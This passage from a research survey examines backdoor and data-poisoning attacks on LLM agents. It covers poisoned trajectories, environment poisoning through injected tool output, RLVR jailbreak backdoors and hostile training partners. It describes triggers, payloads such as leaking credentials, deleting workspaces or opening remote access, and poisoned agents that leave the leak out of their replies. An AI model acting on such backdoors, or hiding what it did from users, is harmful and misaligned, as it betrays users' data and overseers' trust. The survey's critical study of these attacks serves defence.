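Boisvert and colleagues' retail tests are closer to in-distribution tests. The 115 test tasks are new, but they involve the same shop and tools as the training tasks. A high ASR there shows that the model has learned the backdoor, but not how well the backdoor would work for a different business.

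Out-of-distribution tests could change the task, the trigger's location, the harness or several of these at once, so researchers should report what changed. Even when the out-of-distribution ASR is low, a user whose work resembles the attacker's training data faces something closer to the in-distribution rate.

### Controls

If a poisoned agent leaks data in 80% of triggered trials, an evaluator should run a clean model with the same trigger before attributing the leaks to the poison. Some triggers contain instructions that a clean model might also follow. In Boisvert and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment, the student models sometimes followed such instructions before fine-tuning.

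Measuring the FTR also requires testing the poisoned model without the trigger. These trials should match the triggered ones as closely as possible, because a low FTR could otherwise reflect easier or shorter tasks. Syros and colleagues used the same task in the same repository and removed only the trigger. In one set of tests, Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier and kept the surrounding text.

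Researchers often omit a comparison with a clean model that was trained further by the same method on the same number of ordinary trajectories. This comparison would show how much of a change comes from the training itself rather than the poison. Hu and colleagues, however, did put unpoisoned models through their whole training process.

Syros and colleagues compared their poisoned models with the original ones, which had received none of the extra training. On one benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoned SFT, then rose to 35.6% after RL. This comparison reflects the choice a user would face between the original checkpoint and the attacker's version, but it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the extra training. Syros and colleagues cite work in which small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on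 clean data, and a clean model given the same RL might have improved just as much.

### What zero bad actions can show

Now suppose an evaluator who knows nothing about any trigger runs an agent on all 115 τ-Bench retail tasks and sees no bad action. If the agent misbehaves in a share q of such trigger-free tasks, the chance of seeing nothing in 115 independent tasks is (1 − q)¹¹⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

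(1 − q)¹¹⁵ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/115) ≈ 0.026

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the trigger-free rate is below about 2.6%. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day could still misbehave about 26 times a day. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean tasks. Running the same 115 tasks three times would not produce 345 independent tests, because an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again.

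The calculation also assumes that the 115 tasks are a fair sample of the agent's future work, which is unlikely if the agent will do anything other than retail service. The resulting bound does not cover triggered behaviour. A well-made backdoor produces no bad actions in trigger-free tasks, so an agent that obeys its trigger every time would pass this test as easily as a clean agent. More trigger-free tasks would tighten the bound, but it still would not cover triggered behaviour.

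### Attacks by stage in *BackdoorAgent*

*BackdoorAgent* compares seven attacks on agents for question answering, coding, web use and driving. BadChain and BadAgent enter through the agent's planning stage, PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison through its memory stage, and AdvAgent and DemonAgent through its tool-use stage. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for each stage, in percent.

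| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58 | 77.97 | 60.28 |
| Claude | 10.43 | 54.82 | 23.07 |
| Gemini | 39.49 | 75.39 | 48.98 |
| Qwen | 35.41 | 55.45 | 54.45 |
| DeepSeek | 27.84 | 38.91 | 42.20 |

Memory attacks did best in every model family except DeepSeek. A plausible explanation that has been proposed is that an agent may retrieve the same poisoned passage at several steps, which puts it back into the model's input each time.

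The abstract of *BackdoorAgent* (Findings of ACL 2026) presents the GPT figures as rates of "trigger persistence", but they are the same average ASRs. They measure how often an attack that entered at one stage ended in the attacker's chosen behaviour, not how many steps the trigger lasted. The framework logs every plan, retrieved passage and tool result, so it should be possible to count those steps directly.

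The averages also combine very different results. The GPT tool figure is the average of about 88% for AdvAgent and 33% for DemonAgent, so it is far from both. The GPT planning figure comes from BadChain alone. The GPT averages leave out the web tasks, where no attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

*BackdoorAgent* reports that agents often keep their task accuracy while under attack, but some of its evidence is doubtful. In one example, the text gives AgentPoison an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.83% and an accuracy of 73.77%, slightly above the clean model's 71.25%. In the full results, AgentPoison's accuracy in that test is 56.39%, and 73.77% is AdvAgent's. In question answering, the attacker's goal is a wrong answer, yet some attacks have an ASR above 90% and an accuracy above 50%. No answer can count toward both, so the two percentages probably come from different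 sets of questions.

In the seven attacks, as *BackdoorAgent* describes them, the researchers altered a plan, a retrieved passage or a tool result while the agent was running, without fine-tuning its model. BadAgent's inventors, however, originally planted it by fine-tuning agents on poisoned trajectories. *BackdoorAgent* tests it only on open-weight models, where its ASR never exceeded 28%. If those models had never learned the trigger, this result may be weak evidence about the original attack.

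## Attacks through the training data alone

An attacker who only supplies data depends on someone else's training run to create the backdoor. A poisoned example for a text model is usually a prompt paired with a bad answer, while for an agent it is a whole trajectory, and the attacker can change any step.

### From poisoned answers to poisoned actions

Let q be the user's request, a₁ to aₙ the agent's actions, and o₁ to oₙ₋₁ the observations that come back between them. The probability that the agent takes exactly the recorded actions is a product with one factor per step:

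π(a₁ | q) · π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) · … · π(aₙ | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

Yang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximizing this product for the poisoned trajectories, and they count the reasoning before each action as part of the action. The negative logarithm of the product is a sum of ordinary SFT losses, one per step, so the attacker needs no special training objective. If only the third action is malicious, the model still learns from the other steps to do the task properly, but it learns from the third to misbehave after everything that came before, including the trigger.

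### Triggers in requests and in observations

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger in WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentInstruct, a training dataset covering six agent tasks, takes 351 of its 1,866 trajectories from WebShop. They had GPT-4 carry out shopping requests while favouring one brand, and kept the trajectories in which it did so. They mixed 5 to 50 of these with the clean data and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the mixture.

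As in the earlier shopping examples, the trigger was either a type of product in the user's request or the brand appearing in the search results. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 test requests for each attack.

| Poisoned trajectories | Share of all training data | Share of shopping data | ASR, trigger in request | ASR, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
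| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The model learned the trigger more easily when it was in the request than when it was in search results. Some of the apparent success with search results was also not caused by the poison, since a clean model showed the same behaviour in 9% of those tests.

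Triggers in observations aren't always weaker, though. Boisvert and colleagues put theirs in tool results and web pages and reached an attack success rate close to 100%. This may be because their trigger was a fixed passage of text, which is easier for a model to pick out from the rest of a page than a brand name in a list of products.

On 200 shopping requests without the trigger, the agents with request triggers chose the brand at most 1% of the time, and only for products closely related to the trigger product. These choices could lead an evaluator to suspect a backdoor, but only if the test set happens to include requests for related products.

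The poisoned shopping agent would look better than the clean one if only completed purchases were counted. With 50 poisoned trajectories in its training data and the trigger in the request, it completed 94% of the target requests, against 84% for a model trained on 50 extra clean trajectories for the same requests. But its average reward, which reflects how well the purchase matched the request, was 48.3, against 61.8 for the clean model.

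### Altered steps with a correct answer

A third attack by Yang and colleagues changed how the agent reached its final answer without changing the answer itself. They took about 4,000 trajectories from ToolBench, a dataset for teaching models to use tools, and fixed the number of translation examples at 80. Three tools could do the translating, and the researchers varied the share of these examples that used one chosen tool from none to all. As the share rose, the agent used that tool more often, and it still completed translations and other tasks about as often as a clean agent.

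The evaluation counted both the runs where the agent used only the chosen tool and the runs where it used the tool at least once. The second count matters if the tool's owner wants to read the text, because one call is enough to do that.

Every trajectory in this experiment came from the existing dataset and showed a legitimate tool working as intended. The attacker only chose which trajectories to include. A reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing to reject, and a filter that keeps only successful trajectories would keep them all. The pattern is visible only if someone counts tool use across the dataset.

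It is debatable whether this is a backdoor or just a bias, since an honest dataset could favour one translation tool by accident. The strongest version requires the attacker to control every translation example, which seems unrealistic for a common task but plausible for a niche one whose data comes from a single supplier. Yang and colleagues tested each of their three attacks on only one target task, so their results show that the attacks can work but don't establish how often they would.

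### Poisoned customer-service and web trajectories

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that reliably causes a data leak. For τ-Bench, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They kept the successful attempts, about 4,000 conversations, and added poisoned ones like the jigsaw exchange described earlier. They then fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data.

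With 40 poisoned conversations, the ASR was 0%. With 80 it was 1.02%, and with 100 it was 97.13%.

The exact position of this jump may not mean much. For the same model at a poison rate of 5%, the researchers report a task success rate (TSR) of 35.40%, plus or minus 2.57 points. That margin is what one would expect from testing a single model on 345 runs, or 115 tasks three times each:

√(0.354 × 0.646 / 345) ≈ 0.0257

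The margin therefore accounts for random variation in testing but not in training. A second training run on the same data might need 70 poisoned conversations, or 130, so an evaluator shouldn't treat 80 as a safe number.

For WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues started with about 45,000 clean examples, each with one observation and the action that followed it. They copied some of these, added the hidden trigger to the copies, and replaced the recorded action with the data leak. With 454 poisoned examples, about 1% of the data, the ASR was 99.1%. The smallest number that had any effect was 225, or about 0.5%.

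The poison rates of the web and τ-Bench attacks are not directly comparable, because a τ-Bench example is a whole conversation and a WebArena example is a single step. The web attack seems to need more examples but a lower poison rate. However, if a typical τ-Bench conversation contained ten agent steps and the attacker poisoned one of them, poisoning 100 of 4,000 conversations would poison only 0.25% of the steps.

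Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on clean retail data alone, which gives a fair baseline for usefulness. Its TSR was 41.7%, while the models trained at poison rates of 5%, 25% and 50% scored 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1%. All three poisoned models scored lower, although testing error could account for much of the gap, and the researchers describe them as matching the clean ones. A developer who could compare them only with the original model, which scored 22.6%, would see a large improvement in every case.

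### Model size, triggers and payloads

At a poison rate of 5%, or 200 conversations, the attack success rate (ASR) on τ-Bench was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 99.7% for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model also reached 99.7% when the poison rate rose to 25%, so it could learn the backdoor but seems to have needed more examples. Because the three larger models all scored near the maximum, this test can't show whether a 32-billion-parameter model needs less poison than a 7-billion one. Answering that would require finding the threshold poison rate for each model.

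Model size made more difference when the agents were tested in a different domain. Boisvert and colleagues took models poisoned on retail conversations and tested them on τ-Bench's airline tasks. At a poison rate of 5%, the ASR was 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1% for the 3-billion-parameter one. At 50%, it was 98% and 55%. The larger model's backdoor therefore also worked outside retail, although both settings are simulated customer service with similar conversations.

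The wording of the trigger had a large effect in the web experiments. The researchers compared a passage of ordinary prose with a string of random-looking identifiers, both about 100 tokens (word fragments) long. At a poison rate of 5%, the ASR was 98.2% for the prose and 8.4% for the identifiers. At 25%, it was 100% and 59.0%, but the TSR of the agent with the random trigger had also fallen from 21.6% to 11.4%.

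Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Another possible reason is that web pages are already full of identifiers, so one more doesn't stand out. A reviewer who searched the training data for gibberish would be looking for the kind of trigger that worked worst.

Small differences between these runs deserve less weight. A 500-token prose trigger reached only 90.9% at a poison rate of 5%, although the main web experiment reached 99.1% at 1%. The setups may have differed, or results may vary by several points between training runs.

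The payload also affects how visible the attack is. Leaking data takes one extra step, after which the agent can return to its task. The web agent trained to go to an attacker's site completed only 5% of its tasks, compared with 14% to 16% for agents that leaked data at the same poison rate. The redirected agent had left the site where its task was, so ordinary monitoring of task success would be much more likely to reveal the problem.

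### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Large datasets protect developers only if a backdoor depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, because the attacker must then supply more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, a larger dataset gives no such protection and may offer more places to hide them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) first tested backdoor attacks in pretraining. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the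 smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, varied the number of poisoned ones, and repeated each combination five times. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, behaved similarly.

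The make-up of the clean data limits what this shows. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. All the other clean examples were ordinary harmless instructions, so increasing the clean data added little that could teach the model to behave well in the situation the attacker targeted.

Two results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters for agents. In one experiment, they kept the 50 poisoned shopping trajectories and added about 3,800 general conversations to the training data, which reduced the poisoned share from 2.6% to 0.9%. The ASR barely changed when the trigger was in the request, from 100% to 99%, but fell from 78% to 64% when it was in the search results. In another, they broadened the trigger to many more kinds of product, and the ASR fell to 68% for the request and 61% for the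 search results. They attribute this drop to clean trajectories in which customers asked for those products and the agent bought other brands.

Clean data probably weakens a backdoor most when it includes examples of the trigger followed by normal behaviour. An attacker can be fairly sure that the developer has no such examples if the trigger is invented, but not if it is a common phrase.

Boisvert and colleagues describe their work as extending the finding of Souly and colleagues to agents. They show that a small number of poisoned trajectories can be enough to plant a backdoor. But on τ-Bench they kept the clean data at about 4,000 conversations, so 100 poisoned conversations always meant a poisoning rate of 2.5%, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the number or the rate mattered.

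For a dataset of 100,000 trajectories, like the one Raoof and colleagues used to train their open agent, an attacker would need about 100 poisoned trajectories if success depends on their number and 2,500 if it depends on their share. Souly and colleagues leave agentic backdoors to future work and do not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. An experiment that held the poisoned trajectories at 100 and increased the clean ones tenfold would do much to settle whether number or share matters for agents.

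### Poisoning through the environment

An attacker who controls only a web page or a tool can still poison the training data by misleading the teacher model. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

Their web experiment followed an existing method for collecting trajectories without human supervision. Hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each assigned a different personality, explored websites for up to 40 steps. Some pages contained hidden text that presented sending data to a server as a requirement for using the site, and the exploring model sometimes complied. Every four steps, another copy read a summary of the explorer's actions and wrote a goal that would explain them. After the scoring step described earlier, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the trajectories that best fitted their goals.

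This kind of scoring catches aimless wandering but seems poorly suited to catching an attack. The goal is written to fit whatever the explorer did, and a trajectory can fit its goal very well while including one harmful step.

On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log compliance checks, and its output contained the malicious instructions. This poisoned 200 of about 4,000 training conversations. The poisoning did not visibly harm the student's performance on ordinary tasks. Its task success rate was 43.8%, compared with 41.7% for the same model trained on clean retail data.

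As described earlier, the student's ASR on the injected text rose from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.65% on WebArena.

### Is this only prompt injection?

Boisvert and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. The text that misled the teacher was also the trigger in the final test, and it contained explicit instructions. An agent that follows instructions in a tool result has fallen for a prompt injection, regardless of how it was trained.

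The student obeyed the injected instructions far more often after fine-tuning. This shows that the attack changed the weights in the attacker's favour, even if some of the increase came from the student's greater general competence. It doesn't show what the student learned. The student may have learned to obey that particular text, or to obey injected instructions in general. Or it may have learned to link some harmless part of the text with the malicious action, in which case it would no longer need the instructions.

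The last of these would be the most serious, and the researchers' notation allows for it. They write the poisoned observation as (o, t, j), where o is the ordinary content, t the trigger and j the injected instructions. An attacker could use t and j together during data collection and only t afterwards. In the experiments, however, the whole injected text was the trigger, so the student never had to respond to t alone.

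Two further tests would distinguish these possibilities. Showing the student t without j would test whether it still needs the instructions, and showing it a differently worded injection that asks for a different action would test whether it has become more obedient in general. The direct-poisoning experiments give some reason to expect t alone to work, because agents in those experiments learned to react to text that contained no instruction. But in the environment-poisoned data, t never appears without j, so the student can't learn from it which part to respond to.

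For now, the experiment is best described as training an agent to be vulnerable to one prompt injection. This still helps an attacker. On both benchmarks, the injection succeeded in fewer than half of the student's tasks before fine-tuning and in more than 90% afterwards, and the attacker never edited the dataset. The attacker has to show the agent the instructions again after deployment, which gives a filter another chance to catch them, but the two runtime filters the researchers tried made little difference.

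### Poisoned prompts with an honest reward checker

A data supplier can corrupt less in RL, because the training data contains no recorded responses. In RL with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule sets the reward, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in this kind of training by adding prompts, without changing the reward checker. The payload was a jailbreak, meaning that the model answers harmful requests it would normally refuse. Each poisoned prompt combined a harmful request with a problem that the checker could grade, and its instructions tied the two together so that a refusal ended the whole reply. The checker worked as designed and graded only the answer to the problem, so the model earned a reward if it complied and solved the problem, but not if it refused.

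The training method was GRPO. Among several attempts at the same prompt, attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two comply and solve the problem, for a reward of 1, and six refuse, for a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two compliant attempts score about +1.73 each and the six refusals about −0.58, so the model shifts towards compliance. If all eight attempts refuse, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The attack can therefore only amplify something the model already does occasionally. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do produce harmful answers now and then if one samples often enough.

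They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Across five models and the three subjects, ASR in their results averaged about 69% when the trigger was present, compared with about 15% for the same models given the trigger after RL on clean data. The abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures if it means percentage points. The attack worked about equally well at different dataset sizes as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same, which fits what Souly and colleagues found for SFT.

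Guo and colleagues also compared RL with SFT, using 200 poisoned examples for each. On familiar jailbreak tests, SFT produced the higher ASR, 78.8% against 68.9%. But RL averaged 81.9% against 38.9% for SFT on two less familiar benchmarks, AgentHarm (harmful requests to agents) and RedCode-G (requests for harmful code). They attribute this to SFT teaching the model to memorise particular responses, while RL strengthens a broader tendency. The scores for the original model in this comparison seem to mix figures from two model sizes, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

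AgentHarm brings this work closer to agents, but it tests whether a model agrees to a harmful request. The agent backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues studied harm the user during a harmless request. Guo and colleagues say their method is restricted to jailbreaks and requires long instructions as a trigger, which are easier to detect than the short triggers used in SFT attacks.

To plant a hidden data leak this way, an attacker would have to get the agent to leak data during some training attempts, because RL can't reinforce an action that never occurs. A poisoned task could openly ask for the leak and make success depend on it. It's an open question whether the agent would then leak data in tasks that don't ask for it.

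Suppliers of agent tasks may also have more power than this attacker did. A programming task often comes with its own tests, and the model earns the reward by passing them. Someone who contributes such a task could write the tests as well as the prompt, so assuming that the tests are trustworthy may understate the risk for agents.

### A hostile training partner

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, describes an attack on game-playing systems. Developers often train these systems against agents that somebody else has already trained. The attacker publishes one of these agents to serve as an opponent, but can't alter the prompts, the rewards or what the victim observes.

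The experiments used three two-player Atari games: Pong, Boxing and Surround. Most of the time, the hostile opponent plays to win. Occasionally it makes a fixed sequence of moves, which serves as the trigger. If the victim happens to respond with the sequence that the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises the victim's score, so its training algorithm reinforces the moves it made just before. Over many games, the victim learns to answer the trigger with moves that are bad for it. Any later opponent who knows the trigger can exploit this behavior.

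The opponent began a trigger sequence with a probability of 3%. After training, the victim responded to between 31% and 91% of triggers, depending on the game, the training algorithm and the type of network. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable, probably because the reward arrives some time after the moves that earned it. The most successful attack was in Boxing, where the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent spent 30% of the game on trigger moves. An older attack had a similar success rate in that game but needed far more access, because it built the victim's policy directly. Training the victim against several different opponents did not prevent the attack, and further training against normal opponents weakened the backdoor without removing it.

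Liu and colleagues say that the attack barely disturbs normal play, but their results in Pong are less clear. Against a normal opponent, a victim trained without the attack averaged 18.9 points, and one trained with the 3% setting averaged 15.3. At 1%, the average was 18.8 and the victim still responded to a third of the triggers. The attacker's agent also needs some program code, in addition to a neural network, to track its own rewards and switch between strategies, and a careful developer might notice that code.

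Language model agents can be trained with a partner model. In τ-Bench, for example, a second language model plays the customer. If an attacker had tampered with a customer model that a developer downloaded for RL, that model could in principle make conversations easier whenever the agent did what the attacker wanted. The agent would then complete more tasks and earn more reward, even though the developer's reward checker was working correctly.

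Liu and colleagues tested no language models, and the attack is much easier in their games because players have few possible moves. Surround has five, so a player choosing at random produces any given sequence of four about once in 625 tries. The opponent can simply wait for the right response and reward it. An agent is far less likely to make a tool call that sends a customer record to one particular address by chance. A hostile customer simulator would probably have to ask for the action, which would be prompt injection, or reward something the agent already does fairly often, such as offering a refund too readily.

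## Attacks by whoever trains and releases the model

Unlike a data supplier, an attacker who trains a model and publishes the checkpoint can also choose the training method, test the result and retrain if it falls short. It is less clear how much this extra control helps, because several published attacks of this kind use only ordinary SFT.

### The combined objective

The general objective for planting a backdoor, introduced earlier, adds a weighted backdoor loss to the loss on clean tasks:

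L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

Ordinary SFT on a mixed dataset already minimises a sum of this form. Suppose the data contains C clean examples and P poisoned ones, and L_clean and L_backdoor are the average losses on each group. The average loss over the whole dataset is

(C · L_clean + P · L_backdoor) / (C + P)

Multiplying this by the constant (C + P) / C doesn't change which model weights minimise it, and gives

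L_clean + (P / C) · L_backdoor

A data supplier's λ is therefore the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service experiment, 100 poisoned conversations among about 4,000 made λ roughly 0.025. A publisher could raise λ to 1 by giving each of those poisoned conversations 40 times the weight, but the model would still have only the same 100 to learn from.

If λ is too low, the backdoor may not fire reliably. If it is too high, the agent may get worse at ordinary work or carry out the payload without the trigger. Ordinary performance and a reliable backdoor can conflict in practice because both losses depend on the same weights, and the model has to learn from a limited number of examples which inputs should set off the payload. They don't conflict in principle, because L_clean covers inputs without the trigger and L_backdoor covers inputs with it. A model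 that distinguished the two perfectly could minimise both losses at any positive λ, so an evaluator can't assume that a backdoored agent will be worse at ordinary work.

In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues used five attacks to make chat models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Compliance without the trigger rose from 21% to an average of 33% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It stayed at about 10% in the 13-billion-parameter version, even though the trigger worked slightly more often than in the smaller model.

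In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in the agent described earlier, which leaks the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean conversations, and counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. The backdoor usually stayed hidden only when the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones (λ ≤ 1 in the notation above). In that case, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor fired on at most 2% of trigger-free requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones.

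The same runs suggest that, for agents, the number of poisoned trajectories matters more than their share. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, and Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by share. But their clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 conversations, so it is uncertain whether 1,000 poisoned conversations would be enough among 100,000. The threshold also depends on the attack, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 100.

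### What a publisher can do with SFT alone

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) built an early agent backdoor and tested it on agents that ran operating-system commands, navigated websites or shopped online. A trigger in the user's instruction made the operating-system agent download and run a malicious program. For the other two agents, a trigger on a web page made the navigation agent click a hidden button and the shopping agent buy a product the attacker had chosen. The researchers tested three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and two variants of LoRA. The ASR was at least 85% in all 18 combinations of task, model and LoRA variant, and no agent carried out the attacker's action in tests without the trigger.

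These tests were small. Every ASR for the operating-system task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases, so the difference between 85% and 100% would be three cases. Seeing no false triggers in 20 trials rules out only rates above about 14%, by the calculation used earlier for τ-Bench.

Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the training data, but one of their tables labels the same results 100%. Either share is far more than an outside contributor could expect to poison. At the level labelled 20%, the attack on the operating-system task succeeded 35% of the time with one LoRA variant and 100% of the time with the other. The fine-tuning method, which only the person running the training can choose, made more difference here than a fivefold change in the amount of poisoned data.

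For operating-system and shopping tasks, they also tested whether a user could remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the agent on clean examples that did not overlap with the poisoned ones. The ASR remained at 90% or higher in every case, whether or not the defender knew which layers the attacker had changed. This was a fairly mild test, though, because the clean data was 30% of the original dataset, which for shopping is only about 105 trajectories.

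Zhang and Pei also used ordinary fine-tuning. In their attack, the agent looks up stored information about the user and hides it in an outgoing search request. They trained models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters to react to combinations of one to five ordinary words from livestreaming, medicine or education. They generated 2,500 training samples for each combination, which might stand out in a shared dataset but take a model's publisher little effort to produce.

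The ASR was between 94.3% and 98.8%. Zhang and Pei counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the memory lookup and then the outgoing request, so their ASR is closer to what other studies call an emit rate. The FTR was about 1% for single-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. They measured it on 5,000 general-purpose requests, and probably few of these concerned the trigger's field. A harder test would use requests from the same field that contained some but not all of the trigger words.

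Scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation quality, fell by less than 1%. This comparison is with the original models and doesn't measure how well the agents use tools, so it is only limited evidence that their ordinary work was unaffected.

In this attack, the publisher also runs the server that receives the data, and can use the server's replies to steer the conversation towards further personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would leak 7.8 of the 10 fields in a user's profile if the user always cooperated, and 2.6 if the conversation had a 50% chance of continuing at each turn. They calculated these figures from single-turn results rather than measuring them in conversations. The estimates are rough, because with their own success rates, their formula gives between 5 and 6.5 fields for a fully cooperative user, not 7.8.

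Pallakonda and colleagues provide the best-controlled of these SFT results. On new requests of the kind used in training, SFT produced an ASR of 99.6% and an FTR of 0.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model, and an ASR of 99.7% and an FTR of 0.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They also trained both models on only the clean half of the data. In trigger-free conversations, the clean versions chose the right tool call 87.7% and 87.5% of the time, and the poisoned versions 88.0% and 89.3%, so the backdoor did not visibly reduce accuracy. The poisoned models had twice as many conversations to learn from, however, which could have hidden a small reduction.

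The poisoned agents never mentioned the leak in their replies. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models the same tool call and its result, those models mentioned the leak in more than 90% of their replies. The poisoned agents had learned to omit the leak because the replies in their training data came unchanged from clean conversations. An agent's account of its work is therefore weak evidence of what it did.

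### Repairing the agent with RL

Supervised fine-tuning alone worked less smoothly in Kerkoporta, an attack on coding agents developed by Syros and colleagues. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on the trajectories of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that had solved about 2,400 tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

In the first stage, SFT trained the models to issue the payload after reading a tool result that contained the trigger. One payload deleted the workspace, which ended the task. Another leaked the user's commands, and a third opened remote access to the computer. These two ran alongside the task, so the agent could still finish it. Each poisoned trajectory had a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the models would learn to react to the trigger rather than the text around it.

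In the second stage, the models attempted 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks and earned reward for solving them. Syros and colleagues added this stage to repair the damage from SFT, which can train a model to stop using methods that suit it better.

Their stated poison rates of 25% and 50% are relative to the clean trajectories and not to the whole training set. With D clean trajectories and a stated rate ρ, the data contains another ρD poisoned trajectories and ρD matching clean ones. The poisoned share of the final mixture is

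ρD / (D + ρD + ρD) = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A stated rate of 50% therefore means 25% of the mixture (0.5 / 2), and a stated rate of 25% means about 17%. One sentence in the paper implies fewer ordinary clean trajectories, which would raise the first figure to a third, but the formal definition of the dataset supports 25%.

The table shows benchmark scores and ASRs, in percent, for models with the command-leaking payload at the higher poison rate. The tasks in TerminalBench-Lite are done in a command-line terminal, and those in SWE-bench Verified are real software problems from GitHub.

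| Model and measure | Original model | After poisoned SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B, ASR | not tested | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| 9B, ASR | not tested | 84.1 | 83.8 |

RL left the backdoor almost unchanged in both models. This is unsurprising if the RL tasks did not contain the trigger, because the models would have had no chance to learn to ignore it.

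The repair worked much better for the 4B model than for the 9B model. The 4B model exceeded its original score on TerminalBench-Lite and recovered more than half of its loss on SWE-bench Verified. The 9B model gained 0.7 points on TerminalBench-Lite and lost 0.1 on SWE-bench Verified, so its raw scores stayed well below the originals.

Syros and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RL recovers most or all of the loss. For the 9B model, this conclusion depends on excluding runs that hit the time limit. With those runs excluded, its TerminalBench-Lite score fell from 51.3 to 50.5 after SFT, then rose to 57.8 after RL. But a user would count an unfinished run as a failure, and excluding these runs probably removes many of the harder tasks.

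If timed-out runs earned almost no reward, dividing the overall score by the score without timeouts gives roughly the share of runs that finished. For the 9B model on TerminalBench-Lite, this share was about 80% originally, 71% after SFT and 63% after RL. RL seems to have made the agent better at the tasks it finished, but more of its runs timed out, and this slowness might be one of the few things a user would notice.

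### Did the poisoned model outperform a clean one?

The claim that a poisoned model can outperform the clean baseline rests on one result, the 4B model's TerminalBench-Lite score, which was 35.6 when poisoned and 31.0 when clean. The poisoned model scored lower in the other three raw comparisons.

Syros and colleagues report no RL for the clean baseline, so the extra training alone might explain all of the gain. Giving the original model the same RL would show whether the attacker's model performs better than one an honest publisher could release.

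Chance could also have played a part. The published timeout counts suggest that each TerminalBench-Lite score comes from about 100 runs. In that case the standard error of a score near 31% is about

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points, which is the size of the gap. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that at least one poisoned model scored about as well as the original on two benchmarks. That would probably be enough to attract users who choose models by their scores.

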